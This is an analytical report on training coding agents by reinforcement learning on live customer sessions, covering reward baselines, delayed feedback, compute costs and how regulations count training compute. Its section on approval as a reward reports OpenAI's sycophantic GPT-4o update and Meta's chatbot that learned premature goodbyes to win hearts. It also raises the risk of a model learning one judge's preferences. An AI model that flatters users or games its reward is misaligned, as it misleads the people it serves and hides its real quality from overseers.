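RLinf's open imitation of Cursor's Tab loop simplifies the reward to one accept or reject for each suggestion. RLinf did not have enough users to test this properly, so it had a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, grade the completions from 0 to 10. RLinf trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 3,000 Python examples and tested it on 1,000 others. The average grade rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. If the judge's grades also served as the reward, as RLinf's description suggests, some of the gain may come from learning what this particular judge grades highly. The experiment shows that the software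 works, but real users would have provided a noisier and much less detailed signal.

RLinf also had to replace the usual algorithm, Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. With G attempts, GRPO gives attempt i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where R_i is the reward for that attempt and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. With a single attempt, the mean is simply that attempt's reward, so the numerator is always zero and the model learns nothing.

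The developer can replace the group mean with a baseline b, an estimate of the reward made without looking at the response, and use A = R − b. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) explains that the choice of baseline doesn't change the average update. It does change how much the update varies between samples, and the best baselines are close to the model's true average reward on that prompt.

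Suppose that half of an agent's requests are easy and half are hard, and that in a random half of its sessions, it runs the existing tests before editing anything. An accepted change earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Users accept the agent's work at these rates:

| Request | Runs the tests first | Edits straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% |
| Hard | 15% | 5% |

Running the tests helps by ten percentage points either way, and training has to extract this effect from the rewards. In effect, it adds R − b for each session in which the agent ran the tests and subtracts R − b for each session in which it didn't. The average contribution per session is 0.05, whatever the value of b. But individual contributions vary widely, so the developer needs enough sessions for the average to reach, say, twice its standard error.

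That takes about 800 sessions with no baseline. Users accept half of all changes, so the obvious baseline is 0.5, which reduces the number to about 400. If the developer could run each request eight times and compare the attempts, about 160 attempts would be enough, or 20 groups of eight. Even knowing the exact average acceptance rate for each request would only reduce the number to about 140.

The baseline of 0.5 does worse than the group because it ignores how hard the request was. An accepted change for an easy request gets +0.5, although nearly any attempt would have succeeded, and a rejected change for a hard one gets −0.5, although failure was likely. Most of each reward therefore depends on which request happened to come in, and this effect averages out only over many sessions. In a group, all attempts are at the same request, so a success on an easy one gets only about +0.1.

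In this example, training on single attempts takes two and a half times as much data. A company with Cursor's traffic can collect that much, particularly as its customers pay for the sessions.

Developers can also look for a better baseline. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt, and give less weight to old results the more the model has changed since. Their method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five hard maths benchmarks, so good training does not require groups. But the method needs the same prompts to recur, and customers' requests seldom do. Another option is to train a second model to predict the reward, but Xu and Ding say this is unstable and takes a lot of compute, since the second model is typically as large as the first. OpenClaw-RL uses no baseline and takes the judge's score directly as the advantage.

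Meta found a way to restore the comparison between responses to the same prompt. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million past responses to predict which ones would get a heart from users. They then had the chatbot write four new responses to each prompt, including prompts from real users, and trained it on the ones the model scored highest. The model can score any response, even though users rarely react, but the developer has to generate the new responses itself. Live sessions are attractive because they avoid this extra computation, which also gives a verifier more to detect.

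### Late feedback and stale sessions

The abstract of *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* describes feedback from an agent's environment as usually sparse and delayed. Suppose the programmer accepts the payment-form fix, and three weeks later somebody discovers that it broke refunds. If Cursor kept up its five-hour cycle, it would have produced about 100 checkpoints in the meantime, all trained as if the fix were good. Even if the developer hears about the fault, it has to work out which of the agent's edits caused it, or whether the programmer introduced it later. This is known as the credit assignment problem. Dong, Liang and colleagues say that Echo deals with stretches of minutes to hours, and that tasks lasting days or weeks remain an open challenge.

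Scoring each step immediately, as OpenClaw-RL does, avoids a delay, but it rewards steps that look good at the time. Slower measures depend too little on any particular response. Han and colleagues warn that this makes a user's return to a product much harder to model than a heart reaction.

The developer has to store every session in a form it can still train on while it waits for feedback. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a lack of this sort of infrastructure, more than a lack of algorithms, keeps companies' agents from learning after deployment. Companies have no standard format for recording an agent's steps along with their rewards, and no software that turns customer traffic into training data under proper controls. The paper's prototype, AReaL2.0, puts a proxy between the customers and the model. It records conversations,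 tool calls and results, and prepares them for training without customers having to rebuild their applications.

By the time feedback arrives, the model has also changed. In principle, a developer can correct for this by weighting each old session by the probability that the new model would produce it, divided by the probability that the old model would. But this works poorly for long sessions. If the new model is 1% less likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, it is 0.004% as likely to write the whole sequence, so the session has almost no effect on the update. Practical methods apply the correction one token at a time and limit its size, which keeps the updates stable but leaves them somewhat biased.

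The correction also requires a record of the old model's probabilities. WildChat has none, and its responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Kleine Buening and colleagues had to accept a biased update. Their models improved anyway, which suggests that old data is still useful, though less so than fresh data. Dong, Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in the game Frozen Lake. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at 7.3% reached 31.1% with lessons from its own games, but only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. The larger model may have relied on strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out. This is only indirect evidence about stale sessions, because it compares two different models rather than two versions of the same model.

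*Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that users also change after deployment, both in what they prefer and in how they interact with a system. Older sessions may therefore reflect preferences that users no longer have.

### Limited room to experiment

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model has tried. A developer can encourage odd or reckless attempts in a simulation, but a paying customer expects the agent to do what it already does best.

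*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) gives a small example of how random exploration can do harm. Its method uses a gate to control when an agent triggers extra rollouts. To keep the gate up to date after deployment, the system can override it at random, at a rate that starts at 10% and falls to zero over the first 100 tasks. The paper warns that this is "not free" because some overrides do harm, and it recommends leaving the feature off when conditions are stable.

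Live sessions still contain some variety. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two customers with similar bugs will see somewhat different approaches, and training can favour the one that users prefer. A developer can also limit bolder changes to volunteers. RLinf suggests starting with users who opt in to experimental models, then running an A/B test before wider release. But an agent that rarely departs from its usual methods will mostly improve at those methods and is less likely to discover entirely new ones, which probably helps explain why Cursor relies on simulation for most of Composer's ability.

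### When approval is the wrong target

A developer with plentiful, immediate feedback might still train the wrong behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

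The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable responses. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The process also differed from Cursor's loop. OpenAI describes having the model write responses to prompts during training and rating those responses, so users supplied part of the reward but not necessarily the rollouts.

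OpenAI had only weak warning signs before release. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released it. After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

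Meta's experiment separates the causes more clearly because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
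| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes did so in turn after turn, even though the user had not finished. The model that predicts hearts also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. The number of hearts rose just as predicted while the chatbot became less helpful, so the worst of the three versions would have won an A/B test that counted only hearts. Cursor's published measures for Composer may also fail to show whether it became more helpful.

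Coding gives some protection, because code has to run and the programmer is responsible for it. Dong, Liang and colleagues rely on this when they treat the programmer's final version as correct. But they concede that the final version may be a quick hack the programmer never meant to keep, and that telling such hacks apart from correct code will become more important as models improve. Programmers can also accept code they haven't read closely, and their approval then depends more on how the change looks than on whether it works.

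The argument for training on real users is that they also bring problems that no simulator contains. Dong, Liang and colleagues argue that companies' internal rules and unusual combinations of software rarely appear in public data, and that a model encounters them only in deployment. The large gains at Tencent are consistent with this. OpenAI similarly says of its own failure that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. People had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier and had not prioritized in its safety work.

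Real use exposed the sycophancy within days, but users' ratings had probably helped cause it, and a small A/B test with real users had missed it. OpenAI recognised the problem when its staff examined the model's behaviour, much as Cursor noticed Composer's clarifying questions through monitoring. An automatic loop that trained on approval alone would have reinforced the flattery in the next checkpoint.

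## What the training costs beyond serving the customer

Training on live sessions takes extra compute to score the sessions and update the weights. Generating the rollouts adds none, because the developer would have run those sessions for paying customers anyway.

### The added cost as a share of serving

Suppose a model with N active parameters serves D tokens, which takes 2ND FLOP. The developer trains on a share f of those tokens, at 6N each. It also has a judge model with M active parameters read a share g of them, at 2M each. Dividing the extra work by the serving work gives

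$$\frac{6N\,fD + 2M\,gD}{2N\,D} = 3f + g\,\frac{M}{N}$$

If the developer trains on 1% of its tokens and scores 5% with a judge as large as the model, training and scoring add 3% + 5% = 8% to the compute used for serving. Both shares are illustrative assumptions. A developer might well score more sessions than it trains on, so that it can pick the ones with the clearest signal.

In this example, the judge uses more compute than the learning, but it is also easier to shrink. A judge one tenth the size would reduce the 5% to 0.5%, and a simple rule uses almost no compute. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train a reasoning model in Cantonese, calculating a rule-based reward took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over 150 training steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, describes a judge for coding tasks that saves compute by reading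 only the final change to the code, and only if that change has passed the automatic tests. Other choices increase the compute. A majority vote over three judgements triples g, and a judge that reasons at length before giving its score has to generate those tokens too.

If the developer trains on every token it serves, the updates alone add 300% to the compute used for serving, and any judging adds more. The claim that live sessions need no extra compute is therefore badly wrong for such a developer, though it is nearly true for one who trains on a small sample. OpenClaw-RL's experiments with personal assistants were close to the case of training on everything, with three times as many chips for training and judging as for serving.

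### The saving against simulated training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer also pays for generation. If it generates k tokens for each token it trains on, the total is 2kN + 6N FLOP per trained token. Live sessions remove the 2kN, which saves

$$\frac{2k}{2k+6}$$

of the compute, leaving scoring aside. At k = 1, the developer trains on everything it generates and the saving is 25%. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, count the cost of a rollout in the same way, with 2N per token for generating it and 6N for the update. At k = 10, the saving is 77%.

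Discarding rollouts raises k, but comparing several attempts at each task does not, because the update uses all of them. Chen and colleagues' run with 192 generating chips started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them, mostly because they were slow to finish. That makes k about 2.5 if the discarded rollouts were as long as the others. In another of their runs, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The attempts at those problems provided no training signal, so filtering them out would make k at least 2.2. A developer training on live sessions also discards a lot of what the model generates, but customers have already paid for generating it.

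The formula assumes that a token from a live session is as useful for training as a simulated one. The earlier example with easy and hard requests suggests otherwise, because single attempts required 2.5 times as much data as grouped ones. Updating on 2.5 times as many tokens takes 15N for each token that simulated training would have used, compared with 8N for simulation at k = 1. Live training would then need almost twice as much compute as simulation, and it would need less only if k were above 4.5.

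### From FLOP to chip-hours

A developer pays for chips by the hour, however fast they run. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, tends to be lower for generation than for updates. Garg and Li (2025) explain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory each time it writes a token. With only a few requests, loading takes longer than the arithmetic. Extra requests can share the loading while adding little time, but a batch of rollouts shrinks as the short ones finish. When Garg and Li had a model answer 40 arithmetic problems 32 times each, about 99% of the responses finished within 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80. An update avoids much of this delay because all its tokens already exist, so the chips can process them in parallel.

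If utilisation is 10% for generation and 30% for updates, dividing each amount of work by its utilisation gives 2k/0.1 = 20k for generation and 6/0.3 = 20 for the update. The saving then becomes k/(k + 1).

| Tokens generated per token trained on (k) | Saving in FLOP | Saving in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 45% | 71% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% |

These rates are rough assumptions. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning as a whole, it gives 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Measurements of real training suggest that 30% is optimistic for updates on long agent sessions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pretraining, but only 13.7% for later training with a 32,000-token context and 7.7% with a 512,000-token context. The trainer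 in Chen and colleagues' first run reached 10.5%.

The saving depends on the two rates only through their ratio. If updates also ran at 10%, the saving would fall back to 25% at k = 1 and 77% at k = 10. In the example where live training needs 2.5 times as many tokens, it breaks even at a much lower k with the assumed rates, and comes out ahead once k exceeds 1.5.

An update takes three times as many FLOP as serving the same tokens but, at three times the utilisation, the same number of chip-hours. Training on 1% of the tokens and judging 5% therefore adds 6% to the chip-hours for serving, assuming the judge runs at 10% utilisation, as serving does. Training on all the tokens doubles the chip-hours but quadruples the FLOP, so a verifier who can count only chip-hours has a smaller increase to detect than one who can count operations.

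### How published runs divide the work

Most published figures for generation's share of training are far above the 25% that the FLOP formula gives at k = 1. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In their own tests, which used records of requests to a production system, generation took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned for longer. They attribute the lower figures to the shorter responses typical of production use.

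The split between generation and updates can reverse within one project. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, which trained a model with 3 billion active parameters, updates took 41% of the training time and generation took 23%. In the second stage, when responses had grown to about 3,700 tokens on average, generation took 87%. A few responses reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time.

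Agents make generation slower still, because the model has to wait for its tools. *PEARL* (2026) reports a run on software engineering tasks in which generation took 81.8% of the time, even though it used four times as many chips as the updates. If the two stages took turns, generation accounted for about 95% of the chip-hours in use.

These figures are shares of time, and chips spend much of that time waiting. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation took 70–80% of training time. In one workload, waiting for the slowest worker took up about half of all chip time. Doubling the number of chips used for generation made the whole process only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, because a single long response cannot be split among more machines.

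Developers who generate rollouts and train at the same time have to divide their chips between the two stages. Reflection's production system for Beam had up to 8,576 chips for generation (82% of the total) and 1,920 for training. An even split is also common. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on an agent that operates computers, used 256 chips for each stage, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a coding run with 32 for each.

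In Sequoia Capital's interview, Federico Cassano of Cursor calls it a "myth" that reinforcement learning needs far more FLOP for inference than for training, and blames poorly optimised open-source software. Training is effectively three forward passes and generation is one, so in theory a developer needs one generating chip for every three training chips, which is the 25% from the formula. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, also interviewed, says the conventional division is one third for training and two thirds for inference. Cursor had not entirely escaped the problem either. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that the company could use slower, more precise arithmetic in the backward pass because that pass was not the bottleneck.

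Live training removes the generating chips from the training budget, including the time they spend waiting. For a developer whose simulated runs resemble Beam's, this saving would be much larger than the saving measured in FLOP. A developer with Cassano's ideal system would save only about a quarter.

### One five-hour cycle

Cursor has not published the compute for its live updates, but a rough estimate is possible.

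| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens trained on per cycle | 1 billion | Assumed; Cursor says it collects "billions" |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | Size of Composer 2; assumed for the live model |
| Cycles per day | 4.8 | Cursor's five hours, assumed to run day and night |
| Chip | H100, 989 trillion operations per second | Assumed; Cursor trained Composer 2 on newer chips |
| Utilisation during updates | 30% | Assumed |

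The update then takes

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

per cycle, and 4.8 cycles take about 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP a day. The result is proportional to the number of tokens, so training on five billion per cycle would take five times as much. The assumption about size is reasonable for recent versions, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 has the same base model as Composer 2. But Cursor's published A/B results come from Composer 1.5, whose size may have been different.

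At 30% utilisation, one cycle needs about 180 chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for a slightly restricted version of the H100, so a cycle would cost $270 to $540, and a day's updates at most about $2,600. At 10% utilisation, all these figures triple, but they remain small for a company that, according to Cassano, has tens of thousands of chips. One full Qwen-CUA run of 1,000 updates took about 61,440 chip-hours, including generation, which Cursor's live updates would take about ten weeks to use at 30% utilisation.

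Spread evenly over five hours, 180 chip-hours would keep 36 chips busy. The developer probably could not use so few, because the chips also have to hold the model in memory. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A model with 1.04 trillion parameters would therefore fill the memory of about 208 H100s, unless the developer moved part of the data elsewhere. That many chips would finish the update in about 52 minutes and could then sit idle for about four hours, waiting for new sessions, which fits Cassano's complaint about idle chips. If the developer reserves the chips for training, it pays for around 1,000 chip-hours per cycle and uses 180. It could instead give them other work between updates.

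Jackson and colleagues write of extracting a training signal from "trillions of tokens", but don't say over what period. If Cursor served one trillion tokens a day with models of this size, the 4.8 billion it trained on would make f about 0.5%. The updates would then add 1.4% to the FLOP for serving and only about 0.5% to the chip-hours. Even so, at 9.2 × 10^20 FLOP a day, the updates pass 10^22 FLOP, the lowest threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in 11 days.

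### What the estimates leave out

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, adds a term for attention, the comparison between tokens, which the 2N and 6N rules ignore. With L layers, H attention heads of width Q and a text of S tokens, the term is 4LHQS per token for inference and 12LHQS for training. It triples from serving to training, just as 2N triples to 6N, so the ratio in the added-cost formula stays the same, but the totals can change a lot. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, 64 heads of width 128 and 32 billion active parameters, attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model once a token has about 33,000 others before it. Many current models use forms of attention that need fewer operations.

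The share of compute that training adds to serving depends on caching. An agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the server stores its earlier calculations to avoid repeating them. The formula assumes perfect caching, with each token processed once. During Beam's training, the cache supplied more than 94% of the input, but the model still processed more new input tokens than it generated through much of the run. When a cache fails, serving takes more compute, so training adds a smaller share. But a server can also reuse its work on the standard instructions that open every customer's session, while a trainer would normally process them again each time. Updating on a session can then take more than three times as much compute as serving it.

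Updates often include extra forward passes. Cassano says that in simulated training, Cursor reruns the forward pass to recalculate the probability of each token, because the model has changed since it generated them. If this is separate from the update's own forward pass, it adds 2N per token. Beam's trainer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which adds roughly another 2N. With both, training takes 10N per token, the 3f in the formula becomes 5f, and the total for the worked cycle rises to 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Reflection follows the usual practice of leaving the recalculation of intermediate results out of its utilisation figures. A verifier comparing declared FLOP with what the chips actually did would need to know whether the developer counts it.

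The resources needed for the backward pass are harder to reduce. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this requirement as a physical constraint on anyone trying to disguise training.

Cursor also tests each new checkpoint before release, and no customer pays for those sessions. A suite of 1,000 tasks at 50,000 tokens each, both assumed figures, would take 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 2% of the update. Repeating every task ten times would raise that to 17%. Releasing the checkpoint also takes compute, because calculations cached under the old weights don't match the new weights. Beam's system lets the model finish its current turn and then reprocesses the whole conversation under the new weights. A live product that did the same would have to reprocess every open session at each release, four or five times a day.

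The savings do not include expenses unrelated to AI chips. Simulated training needs computers for the agent to work on and tasks for it to attempt. Qwen-CUA ran up to 2,000 simulated environments at once, and Beam's ran on more than 20 clusters of machines. Reflection also gathered several million tasks, some from vendors it describes as expensive, and kept nearly one million. In a live session, the customer supplies the task and usually the computer.

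### Free and subsidised sessions

Jackson and colleagues do not divide Cursor's sessions into paid and free ones, and Cursor has not published what share of its serving costs is covered by users. That share affects the money saved but not the FLOP. If users cover half the cost of their sessions and the developer subsidises the rest to collect training data, the saving in chip costs drops from 50% to 25% at k = 1 and the assumed utilisation rates. If the sessions are free and exist only for their data, the developer saves nothing on generation. It pays for rollouts as it would in a simulation, except that real people supply the tasks and the reactions.

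Most free sessions probably have a purpose other than training, such as attracting customers who will pay later. If so, the developer would have run them anyway, and using them as episodes costs nothing extra. These sessions are hard to separate from those run to collect training data, because a company can value the same free session both as advertising and as data.

Many of the sessions that developers can train on may be subsidized. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub exclude their main business products from training by default, so most of these sessions come from individuals, some of whom pay nothing. Developers therefore often can't train on sessions from the customers most likely to cover the full cost of serving them.

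Simulated generation can also be cheaper than its chip-hours would imply. Dzhulgakov points out that when demand is low, a developer can treat its serving chips as one pool and use the spare ones for simulated rollouts. Cursor did this while training Composer 2. If those chips would otherwise have been idle, the rollouts cost little more than electricity, so using live sessions instead saves less money.

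## Whether counting rules include sessions that customers paid for

Suppose the agent fixes the payment form on Monday and its developer trains on the session on Tuesday. In the earlier example, serving the session took 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP and training on it took 6.6 × 10^15. A ban on all training would apply only to Tuesday's update, but under a cap on training compute, somebody has to decide whether Monday's FLOP now count too.

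### Three conventions

The narrowest convention counts only the computation used for scoring and updates. The argument for it is that the developer would have served the session anyway, so the decision to train added only this computation.

A second convention also counts the compute used to generate every session the developer trains on, which raises the total for the bug fix to 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP. A rollout teaches the model the same thing whoever paid for it. If a rule counted simulated rollouts but not live ones, a developer could reduce its declared compute by switching from simulated to live rollouts, without making the model less capable.

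The broadest convention counts all the sessions that the developer collected as candidates, including those it rejected. The rejected sessions have some claim to be counted, because picking the best of five usually gives better training data than taking whichever comes first. If the developer trains on D tokens after collecting c times as many, the three conventions give

$$6ND, \qquad 8ND, \qquad (6+2c)\,ND$$

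plus the cost of scoring, which is the same in each case. With five candidates for each session kept, the bug fix would account for 17.6 × 10^15 FLOP. But it isn't obvious what makes a session a candidate. A developer might store all its sessions, discard most of them with a cheap filter and have a judge read the rest. The candidates could be everything it stored or only what the judge read.

### The European guidelines

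The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or tampering. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count the compute. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

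Tuesday's update counts toward the model's cumulative compute, because the Commission treats any further development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market". The Act itself did not make this clear, since one of its recitals describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", and a model that learns from customers is already deployed. The Commission also expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total throughout the model's lifecycle.

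The closest rule for Monday's session covers synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated. If the data is not public, the provider should count "the forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data". In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100.

Read literally, this wording covers the bug fix, because a model wrote the agent's side of the session, the record is private, and the forward passes took place on Monday. That leads to the second convention, and the words about discarded data suggest the third. But the Commission counts all 100 samples because the provider needed them to obtain the best 10, whereas a developer would have run a customer's session even if it had no plans to train. The case for counting rejected sessions is therefore weaker than the case for counting sessions used for training.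 Sessions used for training fall under the Commission's general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The annex on counting doesn't list customers' sessions as either included or excluded.

Under that list, providers can leave out the compute for training a reward model and for recalculating intermediate results to save memory. The list does not mention the compute for running a judge over customers' sessions, which probably counts under the general rule.

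A provider could end up using the narrowest convention without choosing to, because both of the European Commission's methods for estimating compute can leave out the sessions. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. A provider that applies it to its training cluster will miss the sessions, because they ran on other chips. The second multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. This covers a forward and a backward pass over each training token, but not the earlier computation that generated the token.

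The guidelines also define training compute more narrowly for a model without systemic risk, as only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which appears to leave out Monday's session. This could matter to a company that builds on somebody else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Such a company takes on a provider's obligations for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The updates in the worked example of a five-hour cycle would reach the lower limit in 36 days and the higher one in about ten years. But the Commission does not say whether "the modification" means one cycle or the whole series.

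### Other tests for what counts

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting any computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The second question matters for systems that learn from their own behaviour. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both. They would also count reinforcement learning loops in which a model's outputs determine what it trains on next. Cursor's loop fits this description because it waits for sessions with the latest checkpoint. Their test therefore supports the second convention for Cursor,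 but not the third, because they exclude outputs that are never used to calculate an update.

The answer could be different for a developer that trains on archived sessions. Erben and colleagues recommend not counting the generation of synthetic data that other training runs could reuse, and for the open model Tülu 405B, they put even the model's own answers in this category. Stored sessions seem to belong there too. For example, Tencent's Echo trains on the code that programmers ended up with, and that code could be used to train almost any completion model. So the same bug fix might count if the developer trained on it within five hours but not if it was archived first, although the model would learn from it either way. The Commission's rule avoids this difficulty by counting the generation of all private synthetic data, reusable or not.

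In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all the compute a developer spends "upstream of the final AI system", including the creation of datasets. That seems to cover turning customers' sessions into a training set. But their definition of development excludes "operations", which clearly include serving customers. They do not discuss computation that both serves a customer and produces training data. Counting the sessions that the developer trains on would fit their argument better, since they aim to close loopholes.

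They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and money, so that each can catch projects that fall below the other. A cost threshold would help little here, because the updates in the worked cycle cost only a few hundred dollars each time at the assumed utilisation.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends leaving "discarded versions or branches" of a model out of the compute count, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It doesn't mention rollouts or generated data. By the same reasoning, a developer could leave out the sessions it rejected, but not the ones it trained on, since their information does end up in the model. Casper and colleagues object that exclusions like this let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

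The Forum also suggests that when several variants of a foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. A developer that produces a checkpoint every five hours would have nearly 900 in that time. Reporting on all of them would be pointless, but a single report would show little about how the model changed over the period.

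### California and the draft treaty

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a State of California law on the most advanced AI models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so it clearly covers Tuesday's update. The definition doesn't mention the computation that produces training data, so Monday's session may or may not count.

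The law's reporting rule is likely to matter sooner than its threshold. A developer of a frontier model has to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers set their own criteria for what is substantial and describe them in a published framework. One five-hour update would rarely qualify, but several hundred might add up to a substantial change. The law does not specify whether to compare each checkpoint with the previous one or with the last one the developer reported on.

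California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. One factor it must consider is whether anyone outside the company can verify that a model is covered. If the definition included candidate sessions, outsiders would struggle to verify this, because only the developer knows which sessions it considered.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run to include "iterative self-play" as well as reinforcement learning. A model that learns by self-play has to generate its own games, which suggests that generation is part of training. But neither the definitions nor the article on training explains how to count rollouts, let alone those that customers paid for.

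### Can anyone trace the compute behind the data?

Developers could argue for counting updates alone on the grounds that nobody can reliably trace generated data to the computation that produced it. Erben and colleagues describe this problem in detail. One developer might generate 10 responses and keep the best, while another generates 100, so two identical training examples can represent very different amounts of compute. Data also passes between companies. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model responses, drew on 17 models, and the developers of many of them had not disclosed their compute. An auditor may not even be able to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote.

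Casper and colleagues reply that they would let developers use reasonable estimates instead of exact counts, as accountants do when they value an asset with no market price. They would also require an itemised report that explains each estimate. The European Commission similarly accepts an error of up to 30% and asks providers to document their assumptions.

The objection is also much weaker for live sessions than for data of unknown origin. The developer's own model generated the sessions, so the developer knows the model's size. An on-policy loop also has to track which checkpoint produced each session. If the developer trains once on each token, generation adds exactly a third to the compute for updates under the 2N and 6N rules. A verifier who trusts the figure for updates can multiply it by 4/3 to get the second convention's total. If the developer trains on the same sessions several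 times, the result is an upper limit, because the developer generated them only once.

The third convention is harder to apply because the developer would have to record every session it considered and when each rejection happened. The developer could also shrink the total by choosing sessions at random before looking at them, then claiming that the rest were never candidates.

Any convention that counts generation compute must also cover sessions that the developer uses to train two models. It could count that compute toward both models, split it between them, or count it only toward the first. None of these texts gives a rule for live sessions.

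### Time to reach a threshold

In the worked cycle, a developer trains a model with 32 billion active parameters on a billion tokens, 4.8 times a day. The table shows how long the developer would take to reach two of the limits, starting from zero and leaving out scoring.

| What counts | FLOP per day | Time to 10^23 (draft treaty, post-training) | Time to 10^25 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 9.2 × 10^20 | 108 days | 30 years |
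| Updates and the sessions trained on | 1.2 × 10^21 | 81 days | 22 years |
| Updates and all candidates, at five per session kept | 2.5 × 10^21 | 41 days | 11 years |
| Updates and every session served, at a trillion tokens a day | 6.5 × 10^22 | 1.5 days | 5 months |

The choice between the first two rows changes the result by only a quarter. Uncertainty about the amount of training matters more, since training on five billion tokens per cycle would cut the 108 days to 22. Scoring could also matter more, because if a judge as large as the model read five billion tokens per cycle, the developer would reach 10^23 FLOP in 41 days even without counting sessions.

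The last two rows apply the same convention but define a candidate differently. If every session served counts as a candidate, serving makes up nearly 99% of the total, and the developer breaks the treaty's limit within two days, mainly because it has many customers. To be workable, the third convention would need a much narrower definition, such as sessions that a judge has scored.

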